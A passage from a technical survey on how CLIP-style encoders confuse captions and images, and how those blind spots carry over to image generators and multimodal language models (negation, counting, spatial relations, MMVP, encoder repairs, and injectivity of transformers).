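Stable Diffusion and Midjourney may fail on the same prompts because both probably rely on CLIP. That can't explain failures that carry over to DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder. Tong and colleagues suggest that these occur because the training data of different encoders have the same gaps. Gaps in the data could also affect the generator directly. If captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture, a generator trained on them has few examples of how to leave things out, even if its encoder represents "without" well.

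Tong and colleagues connect the shared component to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, 1% of good applicants lose both jobs, but if they use the same screening program, 10% do. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that the overall quality of decisions can fall when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each user alone.

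Because of this monoculture, a user whose prompt produces a wrong picture may not get a better one by switching to another service. Tong and colleagues conclude that components many systems reuse need stricter testing before release. They add that repairing CLIP afterwards would not be enough, because most generators built on it would need retraining on the new embeddings.

Studies of other systems suggest that shared data can matter as much as a shared model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but the effect of sharing a pretrained model varied with how each user adapted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models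 from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), greater variety among models is possible in theory, but standard training often fails to produce it.

A more direct test is to replace the encoder and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing its text encoder with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negation. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 14.5% to 14.9% overall, and from 44.1% to 44.3% on prompts with a single negated statement. The two runs also used different settings for how strongly the prompt guides the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. Still, the result fits Tong and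 colleagues' warning that a better encoder does little for a generator that hasn't learned to use it.

### Negation in current generators

The full benchmark has 4,800 prompts and covers eleven generator configurations. An image must contain every object in the prompt, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Object detectors and other vision models check the images, and their results match the majority of human annotators about as well as individual annotators do. Every configuration except the two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one.

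The problem is clearest with colour. Across the generators, accuracy was 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" and 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Most cups aren't red, so a generator that ignored the whole phrase "non-red" would probably have done much better. The generators probably respond to "red" and miss the "non-".

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared images generated from positive and negated versions of the same prompt. Human annotators judged 600 pairs from two open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. What the negated prompt ruled out was still visible in 87.3% of the images generated from it. It appeared in the negated prompt's image but not in the positive one's in only 3 of the 600 pairs. The generators therefore mostly fail to act on the negation, but almost never reverse it.

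For a larger comparison, they used an automatic score $R^{+}-R^{-}$, where $R^{+}$ and $R^{-}$ measure how strongly the concept appears with the positive and the negated prompt. A perfect generator would score 1. The three open generators they tested scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. Midjourney v7, a successor to the version Tong and colleagues tested, scored 0.027 on a smaller set. Human annotators found more successes than the automatic score indicated, though they often disagreed with one another. The low scores therefore exaggerate the failure. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times the open generators' average on identical prompts.

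Many of these systems no longer depend on CLIP alone. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) lists the text encoders of five open generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium combines CLIP with T5, Qwen-Image uses the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL, and a small version of FLUX.2 uses the language model Qwen3. All three generator families still have trouble with negation, so the weakness MultiMon found in CLIP also appears in generators that use other encoders.

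### Counting

Yue and Vance tested whether number words affect these generators' images at all. The generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Yue and Vance kept the object and the starting noise fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether a larger number led to more objects. The table shows the share of image pairs in which it did, excluding pairs with equal counts. A generator unaffected by the number would score about 50%. People counted the objects without seeing the prompts.

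| Generator | Text encoder | Larger number gives more objects, 2–8 | Same, 12–25 | Exact count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5 and CLIP | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3 | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 99% | 78% | 21% |

Even Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP, usually drew more objects when asked for more, as long as the numbers were small. MultiMon's "numerical differences" category includes pairs in this range, such as three and five juggling balls. CLIP may place such captions close together, but the generator can evidently use some of the remaining difference between them. For numbers above ten, the two generators with language-model encoders did best. They also differ from the others in size and training, so the encoder may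 not be the reason.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's trouble with large numbers arises after the encoder, so comparing caption embeddings could not have predicted it. A simple regression on the model's CLIP embedding put large number words in the right order 89% of the time, so the embedding did contain information about their size. When Yue and Vance gave the CLIP and T5 encoders different small numbers, the count in the image matched one of the two, but with large numbers it matched neither. The generator can draw large groups when it gets the number in another form. Starting from a noisy grid of the object, it produced the requested count in 59% of images, compared with 4% from the prompt alone.

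Image generators also miscount small numbers of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 243 prompts that asked for fewer than ten objects. None scored above 0.67, where 1 is a perfect count. The commercial results are partly out of date, since the OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025.

### Spatial relations

Image generators have become much better at basic prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that the best scores on GenEval, a standard test of such prompts, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. These scores may understate the progress. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's automatic scorer had failed and judged 190 of them correct.

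Tests of spatial relations still find many errors. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tests 23 generators by having a multimodal language model answer questions about their images. Google's Nano Banana scored 61.7%, Qwen-Image 60.6% and GPT-Image-1 60.5%. In Elfatairy and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy on prompts with a single statement and no negation averaged 45.8% for "near" and "far from" and 41.7% for "in front of" and "behind". The spatial failures on MultiMon's list therefore persist even with simple prompts, at least for open generators.

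Hu and colleagues tested newer commercial systems on prompts they chose for their difficulty, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. On the spatial and 3D prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement 18.4% of the time, and Nano Banana Pro 11.2%. On the prompts about quantity and precision, the rates were 13.2% and 17.1%, respectively. These results show the systems' limits but are weak evidence of how they perform in everyday use.

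Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before they went to GPT-Image-2.5. The share of tasks with every requirement met rose from 14.9% to 33.0% overall and from 13.2% to 24.3% on quantity and precision, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts. Rewriting might also help with negation, for instance by turning "a table not set for dinner" into "a bare table", so that the encoder doesn't have to represent the "not". But their benchmark has no separate category for negation. None of these recent benchmarks has one for tense either, so it remains unclear whether current generators can tell "a couple getting married" from "a couple who are about to get married".

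## CLIP-blind image pairs and the MMVP benchmark

CLIP's image encoder can confuse pictures the same way its text encoder confuses captions. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, MultiMon's lead author Shengbang Tong and five new co-authors searched for CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different images with almost identical CLIP embeddings. They used these pairs to test multimodal language models, many of which rely on CLIP to process images.

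### Finding the pairs and writing the questions

Tong's team took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of images from the web. They embedded each image with OpenAI's CLIP and with DINOv2, a reference encoder. A pair of images counted as CLIP-blind if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

DINOv2 is a good reference because it learned from images alone. A second encoder trained on captions would probably miss the same details as CLIP and also give both images similar embeddings, so the search would discard the pair.

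The team looked through the pairs for details that CLIP had missed and wrote simple questions about them, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" Both images in a pair get the same question, but the correct answers differ. The benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. The paper doesn't report how many pairs met both limits or how the team chose these 150, so we can't use MMVP to estimate how often a CLIP-blind pair leads to a mistake.

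### Scores on MMVP

MMVP uses pair accuracy, which gives a model credit only if it answers correctly for both images. Guessing between two options gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=25\%$. If a model can't tell the images apart and gives the same answer for both, it scores zero because exactly one of its answers is right. We would therefore expect scores well below 25% when a model confuses the images.

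The first version of LLaVA scored about 6%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which scored 38.7%, and Google's Gemini were the only models above chance. With 150 pairs, the sampling error is about 7 points either way, so LLaVA-1.5's score is indistinguishable from guessing.

Four volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of the questions correctly. The models are scored by pair, so their scores aren't directly comparable with this figure. About 13 wrong answers out of 300 would put human pair accuracy between 91% and 96%, depending on how many of the errors fell in the same pair. Even the low end of that range is more than 50 points above GPT-4V's score.

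Tong's team also checked whether the order or labels of the options mattered. GPT-4V scored 40.3% with the two options swapped and 37.3% with numbers instead of letters as labels. They take this as further evidence that the fault is in the vision encoder. The check rules out a bias toward the first option, but a language model could also fail to use a detail that the encoder had passed on. As in the test of MultiMon's captions, there was no control group of equally similar pairs that CLIP separates well.

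These scores date from late 2023 and are a poor guide to current systems. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a different test of simple tasks that multimodal models get wrong, gives some idea of progress since then. On its three groups of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66% and 84%. GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71%, and GPT-5.4 between 58% and 79%. One group covers language and knowledge, so not all of the improvement is in vision.

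### Nine visual patterns

Tong's team had GPT-4 name the patterns from the text of the MMVP questions alone, without the images, and it listed nine.

The team then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to find out whether newer and larger CLIP models still had these weaknesses. It tests the encoders directly, without a language model. The team rewrote some of the questions as short captions and added image pairs so that each pattern had 15. A model passes a pair if it matches both images with the right captions, which would happen 25% of the time if each match were a coin flip. The table shows how many pairs OpenAI's CLIP passed at 224 by 224 pixels, and the best result on each pattern among the ten models tested.

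| Pattern | What the questions are about | OpenAI CLIP | Best of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog or a school bus is facing | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether the image contains a certain element | 2 | 4 |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 3 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 3 | 6 |
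| Positional and relational context | Where objects are in relation to each other | 2 | 5 |
| Colour and appearance | What colour an object is | 8 | 10 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | Physical features of an object | 3 | 7 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the image | 1 | 4 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photographer was standing | 2 | 8 |

Tong's team concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition". The best models also did much better than OpenAI's on viewpoint, though they still failed nearly half of those pairs. Model size doesn't explain the differences in score well. The largest model, EVA02, has 5 billion parameters and passed 45 of the 135 pairs, while Google's SigLIP passed 51 with 0.9 billion. More than doubling the size of another model, MetaCLIP, raised its total from 32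 to 34. Higher image resolution didn't help much either. With it, OpenAI's CLIP passed one more pair, SigLIP passed one fewer, and a model called DFN passed six fewer.

With 15 pairs per pattern, each pair changes the pattern's score by 6.7 points. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, therefore advise against interpreting a single run's score on any one pattern. For example, OpenAI's 224-pixel model passed 8 colour pairs and its 336-pixel model only 3, although sharper images should not make colours harder to recognise. The last column of the table also overstates performance, because it takes the best of ten noisy results for each pattern.

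The comparison also favours the newer models because most of the benchmark's pairs were chosen for confusing OpenAI's CLIP. A different encoder would have its own blind pairs, so researchers would have to run a new search against each encoder to compare them fairly.

### Do CLIP's errors reach the language model?

Tong's team compared the two benchmarks pattern by pattern. If language models inherit CLIP's errors, they should do worst on the patterns that CLIP handles worst. The team calculated the correlation between CLIP's nine scores and each language model's nine, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. The 95% intervals below come from the standard formula for nine data points.

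| Model | Correlation with CLIP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Bard | 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 | −0.45 to 0.81 |

The correlations for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, are probably not due to chance. But the intervals are too wide to show even that LLaVA-1.5's scores follow CLIP's more closely than GPT-4V's do. The intervals should be wider still, because the formula ignores the noise from having so few questions per pattern. One pattern may also account for much of the result. OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP scored 53.3% on colour and between 6.7% and 20% on the other eight patterns. If the team used that version, the correlations depend heavily on whether a language model also did well on colour.

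A high correlation doesn't show that the errors come from CLIP, because some patterns may be harder than others for any vision system. Bard's correlation was higher than InstructBLIP's, even though Google had not said that Bard used CLIP. Tong's team suggest that CLIP's limitations affect Bard too, but patterns that are hard for both models would also produce a high correlation. Other models have since extracted more information from the same CLIP encoder, so its embeddings are not the only limit. Experiments that change the encoder and then retest the language model give stronger evidence.

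### Mixing in DINOv2 features

Tong's team did this with LLaVA, which uses a small network called an adapter to convert CLIP's patch tokens into a form that the language model can take as input. In their first method, additive mixing, they combined the two encoders' features before the adapter:

$$v=\alpha\,v_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{DINOv2}}$$

They trained a separate model for each proportion and also scored it on a benchmark of how well it follows instructions.

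| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

MMVP scores rose until DINOv2 features made up three quarters of the mix, but instruction following got worse with each increase in their share. A plausible explanation is that DINOv2 wasn't trained to connect images with language, so its features are harder for the language model to use.

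Their second method, interleaving, gives each encoder its own adapter and alternates the tokens while keeping their spatial order. The language model receives 512 tokens instead of 256, half from each encoder. MMVP accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and the instruction-following score rose from 81.8 to 82.8. CLIP alone at a higher resolution supplied 576 tokens and scored only 6.0% on MMVP, so the extra tokens don't explain the gain.

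Both results are still below the 25% expected from guessing. A model scoring in that range can improve by no longer giving the same answer to both images, even if its new answers are no better than guesses. The experiment shows that DINOv2's features help LLaVA respond differently to the two images, but it is weaker evidence that LLaVA now detects the relevant detail.

DINOv2 also has an advantage on this benchmark, because every pair was chosen partly on the basis that DINOv2 separated it. Results with MAE, which is also an image-only encoder but played no part in selecting the images, make this less of a concern. Interleaving raised LLaVA-1.5 from 24.7% to 27.3% with MAE and to 28.0%, one pair more, with DINOv2.

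At the higher resolution, interleaving raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score to 31.3%, but its score for reading text in images fell from 61.3 to 58.7, and its score on MMBench, a general test, fell from 67.7 to 65.4. Tong's team describe the results on these other benchmarks as comparable to the original model's.

### Repairing the encoder

Later researchers tried to repair CLIP itself, so that a system would not need a second encoder. Several used image generators as teachers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better*, introduced a method called DIVA. It uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from pictures. They add noise $\epsilon$ to an image to get a noisy version $x_t$, and the generator has to predict the noise with the help of a description $c$. Normally $c$ comes from a caption, but DIVA takes it from CLIP's image encoder. It then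 keeps the generator fixed and adjusts CLIP to reduce the error

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\phi$ is the generator's prediction and $t$ is the noise level. If CLIP's features leave out which way the dog is facing, the generator has less information and makes larger errors. The training therefore rewards CLIP for including details that captions omit, and it needs only images.

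Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, start from unCLIP, a generator trained to turn a CLIP image embedding back into a picture, so they don't need to translate CLIP's embeddings for the generator. They freeze the generator and train the encoder. Ma, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GenHancer*, train a small generator from scratch and give it only CLIP's [CLS] token. They found that supplying even 10% of the patch tokens made the repair much less effective, because the patches already contain enough detail to reconstruct the picture, leaving the [CLS] token little to learn. DIVA worked best with some patch tokens, but it too did much worse with all of them.

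*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) described DCR, a method that trains CLIP so that an image and an altered copy of it lead to similar noise predictions, while other images lead to different ones.

The table compares the four methods on OpenAI's CLIP. The MMVP column gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, retrained with each repaired encoder. The ImageNet column gives the share of photographs that CLIP assigns to the right category without further training.

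| Repair | MMVP-VLM, 224 pixels | MMVP-VLM, 336 pixels | MMVP with LLaVA-1.5 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 20.0% | 24.7% | 75.5% |
| DIVA | 25.9% | 25.2% | 31.3% | 75.5% |
| GenHancer | 31.9% | 29.6% | 30.7% | 75.6% (disputed) |
| un²CLIP | 32.6% | 30.4% | 31.3% | 62.4% |
| DCR | 33.3% | 31.1% | 31.3% | – |

At 224 pixels, GenHancer, un²CLIP and DCR passed 43, 44 and 45 of the 135 pairs, and differences of one pair don't establish a ranking. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their own repair, ComCLIP, three times from different random starting points, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on this version of CLIP and 3.0 points on a smaller one. All four repairs in the table beat the original, but part of the gain may come from the benchmark using pairs that are unusually close in the original embeddings, since almost any retraining might move some of them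 apart. This can't explain the whole gain, because GenHancer also raised the score of the smaller MetaCLIP, which the search did not target, from 23.7% to 31.9%.

The repairs did not help with every pattern. At 224 pixels, none of the four improved on the original's 2 of 15 pairs for orientation, and un²CLIP passed no pairs. The best result for position was 3 of 15. Most of the gains came from colour, structure, viewpoint and the presence of features.

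Some repairs also made CLIP worse at tasks it already did well. un²CLIP lost 13 points on ImageNet, although it got better at finding the right image for a caption. Ma and colleagues report almost no change for GenHancer, but according to Wang, Li and colleagues, the un²CLIP team measured only 40.2% with GenHancer's released models. When the DCR researchers grouped ImageNet photographs by their embeddings, accuracy also fell, from 0.53 with the original CLIP to 0.26 with GenHancer. In Li and colleagues' best setup for labelling the regions of an image, GenHancer reduced the average score from 30.8 to 21.1.

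The LLaVA-1.5 results are better evidence that the encoder matters than the correlations are, because only the encoder changed. With each repair, the model got 9 or 10 more of the 150 pairs right. All four comparisons use the same baseline score, though, so an unlucky baseline run would make every repair look good. Ma and colleagues' table gives some reassurance, because the MMVP score also rose with a 13-billion-parameter language model, from 30.7% to 35.3% with DIVA and to 36.7% with GenHancer.

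The encoder appears to be only part of the problem. In the same figures, DCR raised the 336-pixel encoder's score about twice as much as DIVA did, yet LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.3% with either repair. Switching to the larger language model without repairing the encoder helped about as much as repairing the encoder and keeping the smaller model. That comparison is uncertain because *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, whereas the later papers give this score for the 7-billion version.

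Swapping in the new encoder isn't always enough to get these gains. ComCLIP raised the encoder's MMVP-VLM score from 17.8% to 24.2%, but when Wang, Li and colleagues put it into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model, they found no net change over eight benchmarks.

Choosing a different encoder can help more than repairing an old one. Unrepaired SigLIP scored 37.8% on MMVP-VLM, higher than any repaired version of OpenAI's CLIP in the table. Ma and colleagues raised its score to 45.2% with a variant of GenHancer, which still left more than half of the pairs unsolved. The repair studies used the original SigLIP. Its successor, SigLIP 2, adds training tasks such as predicting hidden parts of an image, which *FineViT* (2026) describes as a way to make the encoder keep local detail. Changing the network's design may also help. *DiffCLIP* (2025) modifies the attention mechanism, which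 combines information across the image, and reports a 5.7% improvement on MMVP-VLM over a model without this change trained on the same 12-million-image dataset.

### VHTest and LazyBench

Two other groups used the search to collect starting material for their own benchmarks. In *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built VHTest to test whether models give false details about an image. They searched COCO photographs for pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55, and kept the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. From these they wrote 800 questions, 100 for each of eight properties such as shape, colour and orientation.

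GPT-4V, a strong model, answered 74.5% of the questions about these images correctly. It got every question about shape right but only 28% of those about orientation. The overall error rate may understate the effect of CLIP's confusion, because the two images in a pair are unlikely to differ in all eight properties, and a question about a property they share doesn't test that confusion.

To produce harder cases, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4V explain what might have caused the errors and describe images likely to cause more. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew new pictures from these descriptions, and people wrote the questions and answers. GPT-4V got only 38.3% of the 1,200 new questions right. It had made no mistakes about shape in the first round, so the researchers had to invent errors to base the shape description on. GPT-4V then answered fewer than half of the new shape questions correctly.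 VHTest can find weaknesses that the original search missed, but its final scores don't show that CLIP's confusion caused the errors.

In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used people instead of DINOv2 to judge which images looked different. They took image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, selected those that looked clearly different, and wrote yes/no questions about the differences. They kept images on which GPT-4V had made mistakes. Their benchmark, LazyBench, has 101 images with four tasks each: a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request to describe the relevant detail.

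GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly but described the detail correctly for 84.2% of the images. When it got the yes/no question wrong, its description was still right three quarters of the time. In those cases the encoder must have passed on enough information, even though CLIP had placed the original pair close together. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues call this "model laziness", but a tendency to agree with the question could also explain it, since the right answer to every yes/no question is "no". Asking for the description first raised GPT-4o's yes/no accuracy to 71.3% and GPT-4V's from 28.7% to 52.5%.

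## Whether the confused information is lost or only unused

The LazyBench results suggest that when two inputs have a high similarity, the encoder may have lost the difference between them or kept it in a form that the downstream system doesn't use. Only a better encoder or a second one can help if the difference is lost, but if it is unused, retraining the downstream system or changing the prompt may be enough.

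### Exact and near collisions

If an encoder $f$ gives two inputs $x$ and $y$ exactly the same embedding, then $g(f(x))=g(f(y))$ for every downstream system $g$, regardless of its size or training. Some exact collisions happen before the neural network runs. For example, CLIP converts captions to lower case, so "a painting of Turkey" and "a painting of turkey" have the same embedding, and an image generator that has only this embedding can't distinguish the country from the bird.

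Embeddings that are merely close still differ, and a downstream system may be able to use the difference. Let $u$ and $d$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where $u$ stands for everything two images share and $d$ for the one respect in which they differ. If their embeddings are $u+ed$ and $u-ed$, then

$$\cos(u+ed,\;u-ed)=\frac{1-e^2}{1+e^2}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.99 gives $e\approx0.07$. A system that takes the dot product of each embedding with $d$ gets $+0.07$ for one image and $-0.07$ for the other, so it can use the sign to distinguish them.

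Whether this works in practice depends on the noise, which is anything else that moves an embedding along $d$, such as the lighting or the choice of objects. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sign is wrong for about one image in 5,000. At 0.07 it is wrong for 16% of images, and at 0.2 for 36%, which is not much better than guessing. The cosine similarity is 0.99 in all three cases, so it doesn't determine on its own whether the difference is usable. The searches described so far also accept pairs that are further apart. The limit of 0.95 for CLIP-blind pairs corresponds to $e\approx0.16$, and MultiMon's 0.88 to $e\approx0.25$.

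The intra-modal misalignment hypothesis holds that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are poorly calibrated because its training only compares images with captions. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* concludes that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign of such a fault, which is another reason for caution.

The same example shows how CLIP can fail on a pair even if its embeddings contain the difference. To choose between captions with embeddings $t_1$ and $t_2$, CLIP in effect takes the dot product of the image embedding with $w=t_1-t_2$ and picks the first caption if the result is positive. If the first caption belongs to $u+ed$ and the second to $u-ed$, CLIP gets both right only when

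$$e\,(d\cdot w)>|u\cdot w|$$

With $e$ at 0.07, the right side has to be very small. If the content the images share favours one caption even slightly, CLIP picks that caption for both, which gives a pair accuracy of zero. A classifier trained on the embeddings avoids this because it can learn the direction $d$ and subtract the part that both images share.

### Why language models almost never produce exact collisions

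Many parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can map different values to the same result. Even so, *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost never get identical representations in decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. Here the input is a prompt and the output is the hidden state at its last token, the vector the model uses to predict the next one.

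The proof takes two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and considers the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The network consists of operations such as multiplication, exponentials and smooth activation functions, so $h$ is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the network to its token and position embeddings. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide.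 There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that training has moved the parameters into the set that causes collisions is still zero. Each step is also a real-analytic map, and outside a set of volume zero it can stretch or bend regions of parameter space but cannot flatten them to zero volume.

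The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random initial parameters from a continuous distribution and step sizes between 0 and 1. Quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory, and manually giving two words exactly the same embedding can both produce collisions. The theorem also doesn't cover differences that disappear before the text becomes tokens, like the capital letter in "Turkey". Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts whose states were within $10^{-6}$ of each other.

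None of this rules out near collisions. The theorem guarantees that the distance is greater than zero but sets no minimum, so the example above would satisfy it even if $e$ were a billionth. The tests also use a much smaller distance threshold than the search does. For embeddings of length 1, a distance of $10^{-6}$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.9999999999995, while a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32. Two prompts can therefore pass the collision test by a wide margin and still be close enough for the search to flag.

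Information can also be present without being easy to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a model's hidden states, but it requires the state at every token. The theorem makes it possible in principle to recover the prompt from the last state alone, but they leave doing so efficiently to future work.

### Experiments with the same image encoder

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether CLIP's confusions reach other systems. They compared CLIP with multimodal language models that use its image encoder with unchanged weights. They mainly used What'sUp, a set of photographs of two household objects in which only the arrangement changes, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A model sees two such photographs and must choose the right caption for each. In the first version of their paper, they reported that CLIP's embeddings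 of the two images in each pair had a similarity above 0.99.

The table shows pair accuracy, for which guessing gives 25%. What'sUp has two subsets, A and B. The last two columns show results for versions of LLaVA-1.5 that Li and colleagues trained themselves, using a method that needs fewer computing resources. One version received all the patch tokens, and the other received only the [CLS] token, which summarises the whole image.

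| Relation | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Retrained, patch tokens | Retrained, [CLS] only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (A) | 1.9% | 93.2% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| On or under (A) | 23.3% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 8.7% |
| Left or right (B) | 10.8% | 97.1% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| In front or behind (B) | 7.8% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 12.7% |

The percentages in the first row are consistent with 103 pairs, of which CLIP got two right and LLaVA-1.5 got 96. CLIP matched 101 of the 206 individual images (49.0%) to the right caption. These figures mean that CLIP chose the same caption for both images in 97 of the pairs. We would expect this from a near collision when the shared content favours one caption.

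LLaVA-1.5's success shows that CLIP's image encoder captures the difference between left and right. It doesn't show that a language model can separate two nearly identical [CLS] embeddings, because LLaVA-1.5 never receives them. It uses the patch tokens, which describe small squares of the image and keep their order. The version that receives only the [CLS] embedding is a fairer test, and it failed on all four relations. This supports the search's premise that confused embeddings cause failures in systems that depend on them. The [CLS] embedding may still contain the information, since the experiment tried only one language model with one training recipe.

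The scores also depend on how the researchers asked the question. For the table, they asked the models whether the picture matched a given caption and used the probability of "yes". When they asked LLaVA-1.5 directly whether one object was in front of or behind the other, its score rose from 52.9% to 97.1%. The model was sensitive to small changes in wording, so they chose the wording that worked best. Their results are evidence of what LLaVA-1.5 can do with CLIP's features, but may overstate how well it answers an ordinary user's questions.

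Li and colleagues then tried to improve CLIP itself. After they fine-tuned it on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen, its left/right score on subset A was still 1.9%. Adding hard negatives, made by swapping phrases such as "on the left" and "on the right", lowered the score to 1.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found that hard negatives helped CLIP match adjectives to nouns, so hard negatives evidently don't work for every distinction. SigLIP reached only 3.9% when Li and colleagues let its image encoder change too, so freezing the encoder isn't the whole explanation for the low scores. They didn't train a model from scratch or use very large batches, which might have given a different result.

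Using patch tokens helped a little. A version of CLIP that averaged them scored 9.7%, and adding information about each patch's position raised the score to 22.3%, still below chance. Replacing the text encoder with a stronger one derived from a language model lowered the score to 10.7%.

In the most informative experiment, Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder. They trained it so that its final vector for an image matched the right caption, and compared the two by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. Pair accuracy was 95.1% when the prompt contained a question such as "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?", but 0.0% when the prompt was "Represent the given image". A single vector and a cosine score are therefore enough for this task if the encoder has the question when it processes the image.

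A plausible explanation is that an embedding made without a question has to serve every possible use, so the position of a mug has little effect on it. The question lets the language model give more weight to the relevant patches, which would mean a larger $e$ in the earlier example. A search using this encoder could then flag two photographs as confused under one prompt but distinguish them under another. The benefit was smaller for other relations. With the question, the results were 35.9% for "on" and "under" and 22.5% for "in front" and "behind", compared with about 2% or less without it.

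CLIP's format may also limit what it can represent. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse the geometry of scoring one image vector against one caption vector. They conclude that no embedding space scored this way can correctly represent any two of these at once: basic content, which attributes belong to which objects, locations, and negation. Their alternative keeps the patch and word vectors and scores the whole grid of similarities between them. This is consistent with the better results from patch tokens, though Li and colleagues' converted LLaVA-1.5 avoids the limit differently, by producing a different image vector for each question.

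### What probes can recover

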